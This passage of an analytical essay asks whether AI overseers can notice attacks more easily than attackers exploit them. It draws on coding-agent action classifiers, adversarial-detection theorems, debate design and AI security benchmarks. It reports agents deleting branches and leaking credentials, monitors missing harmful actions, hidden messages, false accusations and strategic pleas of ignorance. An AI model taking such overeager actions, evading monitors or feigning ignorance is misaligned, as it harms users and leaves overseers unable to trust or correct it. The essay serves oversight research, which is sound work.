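Developers have begun to measure both rates for AI models that review the actions of coding agents. In the "auto mode" of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic was mostly worried about overeager actions. In past incidents, agents had deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token, and attempted changes to a production database.

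gu-log (2026) gives the company's figures for the classifier's first stage and for the full pipeline.

| Test | First stage | Full pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The full pipeline raises about a twentieth as many false alarms as the first stage alone, but misses two to three times as many harmful actions. If one action in 1,000 were overeager, about 1% of the first stage's alarms would be real, compared with 17% of the full pipeline's. The full pipeline also misses 17% of overeager actions, but that estimate rests on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

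A harder test gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes 128 scenarios in which an agent had to do jobs such as cleaning up branches or restarting a service, with instructions that didn't make clear which targets it was allowed to touch. Claude Opus, with human verification, judged whether each of 253 actions was authorised. Auto mode blocked 27 of the 142 unauthorised actions (a 19.0% detection rate) and 22 of the 111 authorised ones (a 19.8% false-alarm rate), so on these cases it did no better than blocking actions at random.

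BestHub points out that this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side. Nobody searched for actions that would get past the classifier. The test still shows how far a detection rate measured on typical cases can fall on difficult ones, which an attacker would look for.

False alarms also wear out human reviewers. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most of its individual and team plans in August 2026. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* explains that users don't want constant interruptions. Hyrax reports a comparison in which human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier blocked 937, or 89%. The comparison gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so it can't show whether the classifier also raises fewer false alarms. The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands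 early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This suggests that asking a human whenever in doubt can lower the human's detection rate. In ordinary use, people approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they can review carefully when asked less often.

According to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), OpenAI chose to be less conservative with a model that reviews code. The company preferred fewer false alarms to catching more problems, because developers stop trusting a reviewer that is often wrong. Inside OpenAI, developers changed their code after 52.7% of the model's comments. This figure is only a rough guide to how many comments were right, and it doesn't measure how many problems the model missed. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and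 colleagues, 2026) describes a separate agent that approves or denies other agents' requests to act outside their isolated environment.

### Detecting an attack and withstanding it

The case for a rejecting overseer often rests on the hope that noticing a problem with an input is much easier than answering correctly despite it. If so, an AI system could imitate a careful human on ordinary inputs and answer "I don't know" to the rest, which a method such as amplification could break into easier questions.

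*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proved a theorem that limits this hope. Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make a model give a wrong label. The size of the alteration is measured as a distance, such as the largest change to any pixel. A *detector* is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at distance ε on an input x if it labels x correctly and, for every altered version within ε of x, either rejects it or still gives the right label. Because it must label the unaltered x correctly, it can't succeed by rejecting everything.

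Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that never rejects an input and is robust at distance ε/2. Suppose the attacker changes x into x̂, which is at most ε/2 away.

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all the inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and use the label it gives that input.

The search always finds something, because x is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts x. Call whatever it finds x′. Then

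d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

so x′ lies in the region where every label the detector gives is correct. The classifier therefore makes errors on no more inputs than the detector did.

The same argument appears in the theory of error-correcting codes. If a sender writes every bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits but correct only one.

The search in step 2 makes the classifier too slow to use. A small colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and if each can move up or down by at most two levels, there are about 10<sup>2147</sup> images to try. Conversely, a robust classifier can be turned into a slow detector. The detector rejects an input if the classifier would give a different label to anything within ε/2 of it, which makes the detector robust at distance ε. So the two tasks are equivalent apart from the computation required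 and a factor of two in distance.

Tramèr argues that his result matters in practice, even though the classifiers it describes are impossibly slow, because the construction needs no extra training data and robust classifiers seem to be limited by a shortage of data rather than of computing power. He used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One detector's claim of 75% accuracy at a given distance implied a classifier that would also reach 75%, when the best existing classifier managed 30%.

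Most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks, which were not designed to avoid detection. Researchers later broke many of them, and Carlini and Wagner had already defeated ten earlier ones in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). Detectors and classifiers with mathematically proven robustness fit the theorem much better. One such detector reached 37% accuracy at a given distance, and the best comparable classifier reached 39% at half that distance.

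For an overseer, the theorem means that rejecting every attack of a given size is nearly as strong a requirement as being immune to attacks half that size. A detector might still be fast where every equally robust classifier is slow, so noticing an attack could take less computation than withstanding it. The theorem also doesn't cover how hard it is to build the attack, so it can't refute the claim that noticing takes less effort than exploiting.

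It is unclear how well the result carries over to other overseers, because it requires a proper measure of distance. Tramèr notes that it doesn't cover attacks that paste a patch onto an image, since the usual measure of a patch's size doesn't satisfy the inequality above. Nobody has a good measure of the distance between an honest argument and a manipulative one.

### Abstaining on unfamiliar inputs

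A more encouraging result applies to a learner that can look at many inputs together before deciding which to reject. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker choose any test inputs, however unlike the training data, and know everything about the learner except which inputs it will reject. The learner then sees the whole batch, without labels, and rejects some of the inputs.

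Their method, Rejectron, first trains an ordinary classifier h. It then looks for another function c from the same class that agrees with h on the training data but disagrees with it on many of the test inputs. It rejects every input on which h and c disagree, and repeats the search until it finds no such function. This works because the true function is in the class. If h were wrong about many accepted inputs, the true function would be such a function, so the search couldn't have ended.

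The guarantee limits the sum of two rates, the share of test inputs that the learner accepts and gets wrong, and the share of *normal* inputs that it rejects. With n training examples and a class of VC dimension d (the measure of flexibility from the backdoor game), the sum is at most about √(d/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For d = 100 and a million examples, that is 1%. Ordinary learning, with test inputs like the training data, would have an error of about d/n, or 0.01%, but the paper proves that the slower rate is unavoidable when test inputs can differ from the training data.

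Several conditions limit what an overseer can take from this.

- The learner needs the batch. An attacker who finds a single mistake can submit it thousands of times, and each copy looks normal by itself.
- The class must have bounded VC dimension, and the right answers must not change between training and testing.
- The class must contain the true function. If the best function in the class is wrong 1% of the time, no method can guarantee a total of errors and rejections below the order of 10%.
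- The guarantee limits rejections only for inputs like those in training. If the new inputs have nothing in common with the old ones, the learner may reject all of them.

The last condition makes Dai's objection precise. In one experiment, the learner trained on lowercase letters and then received a mixture of lowercase and capitals. It made few errors and rejected mostly capitals, although there was nothing wrong with them. An overseer like this would reject a plan containing a new kind of attack, but it might also reject one containing a new kind of good idea, and people want more capable systems largely for their new ideas.

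The theorem doesn't conflict with Tramèr's, which concerns inputs that arrive one at a time and stay close to normal ones. Both cover the worst possible attack, however much computing power it takes to find. Other results depend on how much computing power each side has. In *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025) study a defender that can both answer inputs and flag them. They show that classification tasks learnable with modest resources have an attack of size S that fools every defender of size well below √S, a defence of size S that holds against every attacker of size well below √S, or both. The defenders fooled by the attack flag its inputs about as often as normal ones. If S is a trillion operations, √S is a million.

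This either-or can fail for tasks with many valid answers, such as writing text, when the gap is somewhat smaller. Under cryptographic assumptions, Gluch and colleagues construct a task in which a defender that does extra work after seeing the input can succeed where no fixed model can. This result formally supports giving an overseer time to think about a suspicious output, though the task is artificial.

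An overseer can also decide when to abstain by comparing models, without inspecting the output for attacks. The method in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) draws an answer from one of k models at random and decides whether to accept it based on how likely the other models were to produce it. If it accepts nothing after R rounds, it abstains. An answer in which one model has hidden a secret message would probably be rejected, because the other models would be very unlikely to produce it. A larger R gives more answers at greater risk, while at R = 0 the method always abstains, which is perfectly safe by definition. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that the method abstains too often to be very useful, and that its protection weakens sharply when an adversary controls the unsafe models. It proposes identifying the unsafe models and excluding them.

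### Winning by false accusation

A judge who rejects whatever she doubts gives an opponent a reason to create doubt. If she sides with Bob whenever he alleges manipulation, he should allege it in every debate, and she will learn nothing from his accusations.

A judge who believes only some accusations has the same problem to a lesser degree. Suppose Alice is honest and has the better answer, and Bob would win an ordinary debate 20% of the time. If a false accusation succeeds 25% of the time, he does better by making one. The debater with the weaker case therefore gains most from a suspicious judge, and training would reinforce false accusations even if neither debater set out to deceive. The critic in Brown-Cohen and Kenton's maths experiment had learned to do something similar, insisting that solutions contained catastrophic flaws.

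The natural remedy is to penalize false accusations. Irving and colleagues suggest instructing the judge to punish misleading behaviour that the other player exposes, even if the debate then doesn't settle the original question. Alice could win by showing that Bob's accusation was false. But if Bob says only that her argument is manipulative somewhere, she has to show that no part of it is, which may be much harder than refuting a specific charge. A judge could require Bob to name the passage and explain how it misleads, but this would also rule out some honest accusations, since Bob may know that Alice's argument contains an error without being able to locate it.

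The way developers score a critic can create the same incentive. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), contractors rated AI-written criticisms of code partly on whether they mentioned a known bug and whether they covered all the serious problems. A critic can usually raise both scores by writing longer criticisms that make more points. The contractors therefore also recorded imaginary bugs and nitpicks, which counted against the critic.

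### Pleading ignorance

An honest system should be able to say that it doesn't know, because otherwise it may confidently give a false answer to a very hard question. Irving and colleagues write that "honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous." But a debater who could always win by claiming ignorance would never need to answer, so they want the judge to reward that claim only if the debater successfully argues for it.

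In the holiday example, Alice might claim that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. Bob can defeat this claim by naming an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska puts in doubt. If he can't, the judge has some reason to believe Alice.

The test is more exact for a question about a long game. Suppose the debate has room for 100 moves, and Alice claims the game will last too long for the debate to settle who wins. The debaters then play, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could settle the question. If skilled players reach the limit with no winner, Alice's claim was justified.

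Questions that involve chance are harder. Suppose Alice answers a question about an economic policy by describing one plausible course of events. Bob could describe an equally plausible one that supports the opposite conclusion, and argue that single examples can't settle the question. Sometimes he would be right, but Irving and colleagues acknowledge that the same argument might also work dishonestly against a reasonable example, and they leave the problem open.

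They also point out that developers can measure only part of the balance. If debaters plead ignorance on most questions, the method is obviously useless. But if Bob fails to refute an unjustified plea, it is much harder to see that the plea was unjustified. A system that pleaded ignorance on only 2% of questions would look useful and suitably modest, even if those were the questions where a true answer would have exposed it.

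## Evidence from software security

Developers often can't tell whether a debater's claim of ignorance is justified, because nobody knows the true answer. Software is easier to study, since people can usually settle a dispute about a flaw by running the program. If someone reports that one customer can delete another customer's project, a reviewer can set up two accounts and try it, then repair the flaw and try again. If the attack works before the repair and fails after it, it depended on that flaw.

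Several benchmarks use this to give AI agents separate scores for finding, exploiting and repairing flaws. They record how often an agent succeeds with a fixed budget, not the smallest budget with which it could succeed, so they don't measure N(v) and E(v) directly. But if an agent finds most flaws and exploits few of them on similar budgets, noticing was probably easier for it.

### Three tasks for the same 40 flaws

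*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) contains 40 flaws from 25 real software projects. Each flaw had earned the person who reported it between $10 and $30,485. Eight agents had up to three attempts at each of three tasks.

- In Detect, the agent gets the code, a running copy of the system and some user logins, with no hint about what is wrong.
- In Exploit, it also gets a report describing one flaw, and must write an attack that does some particular damage.
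- In Patch, it gets a description of the flaw and must change the code so that the attack fails and the program still works.

| Agent | Detect | Exploit | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI with o3-high | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90.0% |
| Codex CLI with o4-mini | 5.0% | 32.5% | 90.0% |
| Claude Code | 5.0% | 57.5% | 87.5% |
| Custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0% | 67.5% | 60.0% |
| Custom agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.5% | 40.0% | 45.0% |
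| Custom agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 2.5% | 37.5% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent with GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 55.0% | 50.0% |
| Custom agent with o3-high | 0.0% | 37.5% | 35.0% |

Every agent did far better at Exploit, where it is given a report of the flaw, than at Detect, where it is not. Detect requires both noticing and exploiting, because the agent has to submit a working attack and gets no credit for a written suspicion. The report in Exploit removes most of the noticing, so the difference between the scores shows how much the report helps, not that noticing is harder than exploiting. The custom agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploited 27 of the 40 flaws with a report and two without one. An attacker without a report has to notice a flaw in order to exploit it, so for that attacker noticing can't be harder than exploiting, but here it seems to have been most of the difficulty.

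When Zhang and colleagues told the eight agents only the type of weakness from the report, the total value of the flaws the agents found rose from $9,700 to $18,705. Fewer than 1,000 types have been catalogued, so this hint contains less than 10 bits of information. An agent without the hint could in principle try every type in turn, which would take up to 1,000 times as many runs.

### EVMbench and 22 real attacks

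EVMbench, which OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec released in February 2026, tests agents on smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain and often control large sums of money. In its Detect task, an agent writes a report on some code, and an AI judge checks whether the report mentions each flaw that human auditors had found. Since a stated suspicion is enough, this kind of detection is much closer to noticing as defined here. In the Exploit task, the agent has to take funds from contracts on a private copy of the blockchain.

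*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated both tasks with more combinations of models and tools. It also added 22 flaws that attackers exploited on real blockchains after the models' release, so the models' training data couldn't have described them.

| Test | Best Detect score | Best Exploit score |
|---|---|---|
| Original EVMbench | 45.6% | 72.2% |
| Re-evaluation, same tasks | 47.5% | 61.1% |
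| Re-evaluation, real attacks | 65.0% | 0% |

EVMbench concludes that finding flaws was the main bottleneck. Hints raised one agent's Exploit score from 65.2% to 95.7%. GPT-5.2 repaired 90.2% of the flaws when told which mechanism was broken, and the paper attributes most of the difficulty of repair to finding the flaw in a large code base.

On the real attacks, agents did better at detecting flaws than at exploiting them, the reverse of the earlier result. Claude Opus 4.6 detected 13 of the 20 flaws on which it was graded, but none of the five agents that tried to exploit the 22 flaws made a profit from any of them, even with six hours for each. These agents had less help than in the original Exploit task, because they had no hints and had to work out the state of the blockchain and assemble the necessary funds themselves. In some of the 110 failed attempts, the agent may not have found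 the flaw, but that is unlikely to explain all of them, since the best agent had found most of the flaws in separate runs.

These results support the claim, though the Detect scores probably make noticing look easier than it is, because false alarms carry no penalty and an agent can list every suspicion it has. The average also hides how much detection varied by flaw. Nearly all the agents found six of the flaws, but only one agent found each of another five, and none found a further four. Attackers had already made money from all 22 flaws, including the four that all eight agent configurations missed. The attackers' time and tools are unknown, so this isn't a comparison with matched resources. In one of the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 explicitly marked a flawed part of the code as secure, so an overseer who rejects only what looks doubtful would have let it through.

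Skill at one task also did not reliably predict skill at the other. Gemini 3 Pro came last of 26 configurations in Detect but joint fourth of 15 in Exploit. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, came fourth in Detect and tenth in Exploit. Most configurations had only one trial, so the exact ranks are unreliable. Still, an assistant that matches the attacker in general ability may be considerably worse at noticing vulnerabilities.

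### From a fault to a working exploit

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) studied the steps that come after noticing a vulnerability. It tested AI models on 41 bugs in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. For each bug, the models were given the vulnerable source code and the patch that fixed it. The patch shows roughly where the flaw is, so the models didn't have to find it. Each model had 300 turns, each made up of one round of reasoning and one use of a tool. V8's defences stayed on, including a sandbox meant to contain damage. Automatic checks, with no AI judge, recorded how far each model got.

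The table counts bugs out of 41, using the best result from three runs.

| Model | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the fault | Some control inside the sandbox | Some control outside it | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
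| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The eight publicly available models in the study triggered the fault in 135 of 328 cases but never ran code of their own. GPT-5.5 did so once, in a separate test with OpenAI's coding tool. The eight models don't seem to have been short of turns, since they stopped with widely varying amounts of their budget left. The task was possible, because Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that wasn't yet public, completed it for 18 bugs. It usually had some control inside the sandbox by about turn 40 and finished between turns 110 and 200, so more than half of its turns came after it had gained that control.

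Some bugs are hard to notice even when an input triggers them. The usual checks look for crashes and illegal memory use, but bugs in V8's compiler rarely caused a crash because they made the compiler silently produce wrong code. Mythos Preview still built full exploits for three of these bugs.

ExploitGym, another benchmark from 2026, starts even later in the process. For each of its 898 flaws, it gives the agent a description and an input that already triggers the fault. The agent must use that flaw to break into the target and retrieve a secret. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Claude Opus 4.6 managed this for 15 flaws (1.7%) and Mythos Preview for 157 (17.5%). Each attempt lasted at most two hours, with some security protections switched off.

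Mythos Preview retrieved the secret in another 69 cases without using the intended flaw. The benchmark doesn't count these as successes, but an attacker would. An overseer who had noticed the intended flaw and watched only for its use would have missed all 69.

### Why the scores can't be compared directly

The highest exploitation scores are 67.5% on BountyBench, 72.2% on EVMbench and 44% on ExploitBench. Mythos Preview scored 17.5% on ExploitGym. These scores are for quite different tasks.

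| Task | What the agent receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| BountyBench, Detect | Code and a running system | An attack that breaks a general check, or that works now but fails on at least one repaired version |
| BountyBench, Exploit | The same, with a report on one flaw | An attack that does the specified damage |
| EVMbench, Detect | Code | A report in which an AI judge finds the known flaws |
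| EVMbench, Exploit | Contracts on a private blockchain | Transactions that take the funds |
| ExploitBench | Code and the patch for one flaw | A separate automatic check for each step |
| ExploitGym | Code, a description of one flaw and an input that triggers it | The secret, plus an AI judge's ruling that the agent used the intended flaw |

Detecting and exploiting flaws also require different amounts of searching. EVMbench's Detect score is the share of 120 known flaws that an agent finds across 40 code bases. If a code base has three known flaws and the agent finds only one serious one, it gets a third of the credit, though an attacker might need only that one. This is part of the attacker's advantage that Schneier calls the position of the interior. In exploitation benchmarks, the agent is usually given the flaw, which removes the need to search for it, the defender's main difficulty.

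Peng and colleagues found that changing the software around a model also moved Detect scores by up to five percentage points, enough to shift a model several places in the ranking. In a broader review of 100 papers on security agents, *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that researchers often assess these agents in ways that don't allow comparison.

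A better test of the claim would give the same agent the same flaws, time and information, then score separately whether it reports a suspected flaw, causes a crash and produces a full exploit. BountyBench and ExploitBench each do part of this.

### Repairs that only stop the known attack

The high scores for repair are also hard to interpret, because BountyBench's 90% and EVMbench's 90.2% both come from agents that already knew what was wrong. *CWE-bench* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 250 code bases with flaws that the researchers had inserted, without telling them the weakness, its location or the number of places affected. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, found and repaired everything required in 67.1% of attempts, and solved 79.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts. Twenty of the tasks were not solved by any agent.

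They argue that a successful attack is easier to verify than a successful defence. A working exploit shows that the attack succeeded, but a patch that blocks one exploit may leave a slightly different one open, or may work by disabling the feature.

*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes two repairs to a PHP function that produces a range of values and crashed on an unusual mixture of inputs. One repair handles mixed inputs properly, while the other rejects them, including some that ought to work. Both stop the crash and pass the tests that existed before the repair, so a typical benchmark would rate them equally. Only a test that PHP's developers wrote along with their own patch reveals the difference. Like a conservative overseer, the second repair gains safety by refusing harmless inputs.

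Le and colleagues also found that telling an agent how to build and test a program raised the agent's apparent success by about 20% on C and C++ programs. In some cases, an agent with internet access looked up the published fix.

### Firefox and successive Claude models

The best record of how the gap between finding and exploiting flaws has changed comes from Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla, Firefox's developer, rated as high severity. Anthropic then asked the model to write exploits for the flaws it had found. It made several hundred attempts, at a total cost of about $4,000. Two succeeded, but only on a test system without the browser's sandbox. Anthropic concluded that finding a flaw was about ten times cheaper than exploiting it and that this gave defenders the advantage, but it didn't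 expect the gap to last very long.

About a month later, Anthropic repeated the exploitation test with Mythos Preview, which produced 181 working exploits and gained partial control in 29 other attempts. *Firefox 147*, which describes the test, reports that Mythos Preview produced full exploits in 72.4% of 250 attempts, compared with 0.8% for Opus 4.6.

However, almost all of the 181 exploits used the same two bugs, even though each attempt started with 50 categories of crash to choose from. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber tests in the model's system card, removing those two bugs reduced full exploits to 4.4% of attempts, although Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85.2%.

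How far the gap narrowed therefore depends on whether it is measured per flaw or per attacker. Mythos Preview could reliably exploit very few of the flaws that Opus 4.6 had found, so most were still much easier to notice than to exploit. But an attacker needs only one exploitable flaw, and Mythos Preview repeatedly found the two that were easiest to exploit, so for an attacker the gap had almost closed.

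The weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 4.4% to 12.0% without the two bugs. The suggested explanation is that it could identify these bugs as the most promising but couldn't exploit them. If so, it noticed vulnerabilities it couldn't use, as the claim predicts for a weaker overseer.

Later models complicate the trend. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 was far ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 on tests such as exploit development but only modestly ahead of Mythos Preview. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Opus 5, released in July, found flaws at a rate close to Mythos 5's but was considerably worse at developing exploits, and that Anthropic had avoided training it directly on offensive tasks. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as "substantially behind Mythos 5" in exploitation. Mythos 5.1, released in September, did much better than Opus 5 on almost every cyber test that Anthropic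 reports, including ExploitBench and the Firefox test.

So the gap narrowed sharply between February and April and was wide again in a July model. General ability doesn't fix its size, and a developer may be able to keep it open by choosing what to train on. This is encouraging if the developer controls the attacker's training. It is less so when a system learns to exploit its own overseer, because the training then rewards exploitation directly. (Nearly all of these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and the models differ in more than their cyber training.)

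### From a published patch to an exploit

When a developer publishes a repair, attackers can compare the old and new versions to see what was wrong. The defender's work then reduces the attacker's. Let t<sub>x</sub> be the time from publication of a patch until someone has a working exploit, and t<sub>u</sub> the time until a given user installs the patch. The user is exposed if

t<sub>x</sub> < t<sub>u</sub>.

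If attackers need two days to write an exploit and a hospital spends three weeks testing a security update, the hospital is exposed for 19 days to a flaw that defenders noticed first.

ExploitBench simulates this race in the laboratory by giving models the patch to start from. Mythos Preview's runs cost about $204 on average, so three runs on each of 41 bugs cost about $25,000, or roughly $1,400 for each of the 18 bugs it exploited. Google offers $10,000 for the first working exploit of each such bug. On one bug, Mythos Preview succeeded in all three runs, with a median of 118 turns and a cost of $43.

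Lee and Brumley limit turns rather than hours because some providers' models respond much more slowly than others, so their results can't be converted into a number of days. ExploitGym does limit time, and each of Mythos Preview's 157 successes there took at most two hours. But agents in ExploitGym were given an input that triggered the fault, which a published patch doesn't include, and their targets had weaker protections than many real targets have.

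For one V8 bug, the publicly known exploits worked only some of the time, but Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built one that worked almost every time. Lee said that he had privately discussed the same plan with the developer of an earlier exploit, and that they had quickly dismissed it as too complex. An overseer could likewise notice a flaw and wrongly judge it too hard for anyone to exploit.

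Whether defenders can keep up with attackers also depends on how quickly people install updates. Schneier, in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, is less confident that AI systems can repair flaws as easily as they find them, because repair often takes a broader understanding of the system and more testing. Large organisations delay updates in case something breaks, and some older devices can't be updated at all. He expects defenders to gain the advantage if AI makes writing and testing patches much faster. Otherwise, he expects attackers to still have time to exploit flaws before systems are patched. A commenter on the essay adds that makers of safety-regulated products can't release a fix as soon as they have one.

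### False reports and the people who read them

Finding flaws quickly doesn't help much if nobody has time to confirm them. Claude Opus 4.6 reported its first Firefox flaw after 20 minutes. One Anthropic researcher confirmed it, and then two others did. By the time they had submitted it to Mozilla, the model had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged the researchers to send everything in bulk without checking each report.

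Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports, about five for each of the 22 recognised vulnerabilities. Mozilla fixed most of the issues, so the other reports weren't all false alarms, but some had no bearing on security. The Firefox team said that a minimal test case, a detailed demonstration and a proposed patch made the reports easier to trust.

Earlier AI reports seem to have been much worse. Clauday's *Anthropic Mythos Just Found 271 Bugs in Firefox in One Month* says that Mozilla's attempts with GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were overwhelmed by false positives because the models could only read the code. Mozilla later gave Mythos Preview tools to write a test, run it and watch for a crash, and the model found 271 vulnerabilities in a month. This account is second-hand, and the model changed along with the tools, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from running tests. Much of it plausibly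 did, because real flaws are so rare that even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false reports than real ones, and a crash that anyone can reproduce removes most of the doubt.

Getting a reproducible crash takes more work than pointing at a suspicious line of code, but ExploitBench suggests that it takes far less than building an exploit. An assistant that reports crashes can therefore keep F(v) + K(v), the combined effort of finding and confirming a flaw, well below E(v). This is probably the strongest support for the claim in software. However, a rule requiring a crash would exclude flaws that don't cause one, such as the compiler bugs in V8 or a missing check on who may delete a project.

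Confirming a correct report isn't always quick, either. Zhang and colleagues write that reports to bug bounty programmes are often unclear or incomplete, and that resolving them can take weeks or months of correspondence. When they rebuilt the attacks for their benchmark, they often found steps missing from the reports. Christiano is probably right that a good report makes a flaw easy to confirm, but many reports of real flaws are not clear or complete enough for that.

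Companies might have an AI judge read the reports, but it would have weaknesses of its own. Peng and colleagues tested three judges with wrong reports that began by claiming to match the known flaws. GPT-5 accepted 4 of 120, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex accepted one each. All three judges accepted that same report, so it may have been a faulty test case. These are good results, but the claims were simple, and no attacker had spent thousands of attempts adjusting them to each judge.

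### What carries over to human and model judges

Some of these findings probably apply to judges as well as programs. Someone who is good at noticing flaws isn't necessarily good at exploiting them, a small hint can make a flaw much easier to find, and an attacker with many flaws to choose from tends to use the one that takes the least effort.

The method of proof carries over less well to judges. BountyBench can show which flaw an attack uses because it has two versions of the program that differ only in that flaw. Nobody can copy a human judge without her habit of trusting citations. Researchers can come closer with AI models. Zhao and colleagues, who trained judges to reject empty responses, could run the same responses through judges with and without that training. But retraining may also change how a judge responds to other inputs. Like the second PHP repair, it could stop the known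 attack by rejecting some honest answers, which researchers would notice only if they tested for it.

Software developers also have a clearer idea of what a flaw is. Everyone agrees that a customer shouldn't be able to delete a stranger's project. It's much harder to say whether an argument manipulated a judge or gave her a good reason to change her mind, and people rarely write down how a judge should respond to every kind of argument. Schneier expects attackers to turn to users as software improves, and to loopholes that a system technically allows but its designers didn't intend, and most of a judge's flaws are loopholes of this kind.

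The gap between triggering a fault and building a working exploit is the strongest evidence for the claim in software, but it may also be the evidence that carries over least. Part of the gap exists because engineers built defences, such as V8's sandbox. Of the nine models in ExploitBench, four gained some control inside the sandbox on a number of bugs but almost never got outside it. Four others rarely or never got even that far, so the sandbox doesn't account for the whole gap. A judge that grades answers in training usually has no such defences. If it gives full marks to a one-character answer, submitting that answer both triggers the fault and exploits it. A larger attack, such as persuading a person to give a system internet access, may require many steps between a first lapse of judgement and serious harm. Developers can add steps by limiting the effects of any single verdict.

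## How the assumption could be tested on capable systems

Christiano asked for an example of a software vulnerability that stays hard to verify after someone reports it, but neither he nor Wentworth produced one. They disagree about what this shows. Wentworth expects that he usually wouldn't notice such cases, and thinks people would struggle to confirm one even if someone showed it to them. He concludes that the lack of examples is very weak evidence, which leaves people with whatever they believed before.

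Christiano bases his reply on his search for flaws that take one, ten or a hundred hours to recognise, and on software, where carrying out the attack settles the dispute. He adds that people can try to construct hard cases themselves. He cares about whether a slightly superhuman AI system could *find* such cases, not whether they exist.

Wentworth seems right about the flaws that are hardest to recognise. Suppose someone thinks a body of software is equally likely to contain 50 almost unrecognisable flaws or none, and that each flaw would have a 0.1% chance of being found. Even if all 50 exist, there is a 95% chance that none will be found, so finding none should lower the probability that they exist only from 50% to about 49%.

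Christiano's search by degrees can provide better evidence, but only if researchers know how many flaws reviewers miss at each level of difficulty. Suppose there are 100 flaws that take an hour to recognise, 100 that take ten hours and 100 that take a hundred hours. If reviewers catch 80% of the first group, 30% of the second and 2% of the third, they will record 80, 30 and 2 flaws, and the hard flaws will look rare even though they are as common as the easy ones. Researchers can estimate these detection rates by planting flaws and counting how many the reviewers find.

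Finding out what is true about software can also take more than running the program. In *SoK*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) had two AI agents repair flaws from the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest for autonomous systems that find and repair flaws, under laboratory conditions. Of the 110 repairs that passed every automatic check, experts found that 46 were wrong. Their review took about two person-weeks, or roughly 45 minutes per repair. These mistakes are at the easy end of Christiano's scale, yet the automatic checks missed them. Nobody knows how many more the experts would have found with ten hours per repair.

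### A matched-budget experiment

For each flaw in a set, researchers could try to measure the least effort needed to notice it, N(v), and the least effort needed to exploit it, E(v).

1. They collect programs or AI judges with flaws that only the researchers know about, and add sound ones as decoys.
2. They give one group the task of noticing flaws and another the task of exploiting them. The groups can be copies of one AI system or people of similar skill. Neither gets a report, and both have the same time, tools, information and number of attempts.
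3. They count a flaw as noticed if the group gives the right reason for suspecting it, and as exploited if the group uses it to get a chosen result.
4. They repeat the test with larger budgets, changing one resource at a time, such as thinking time, background documents or the permitted length of a warning.
5. They record false alarms on the decoys and compare the groups only while the noticing group stays below a fixed rate.
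6. They plot each group's success against its budget and keep the result for every flaw.

Giving systems the same token budget can change the results considerably. In *AgentXploit* (2026), the coding agent Codex succeeded on 38.4% of tasks with its default token limit and on 46.3% with the same limit as the system it was compared with. More effort doesn't always help, though. Peng and colleagues suggest that a higher reasoning setting may have made a model overthink simple exploits.

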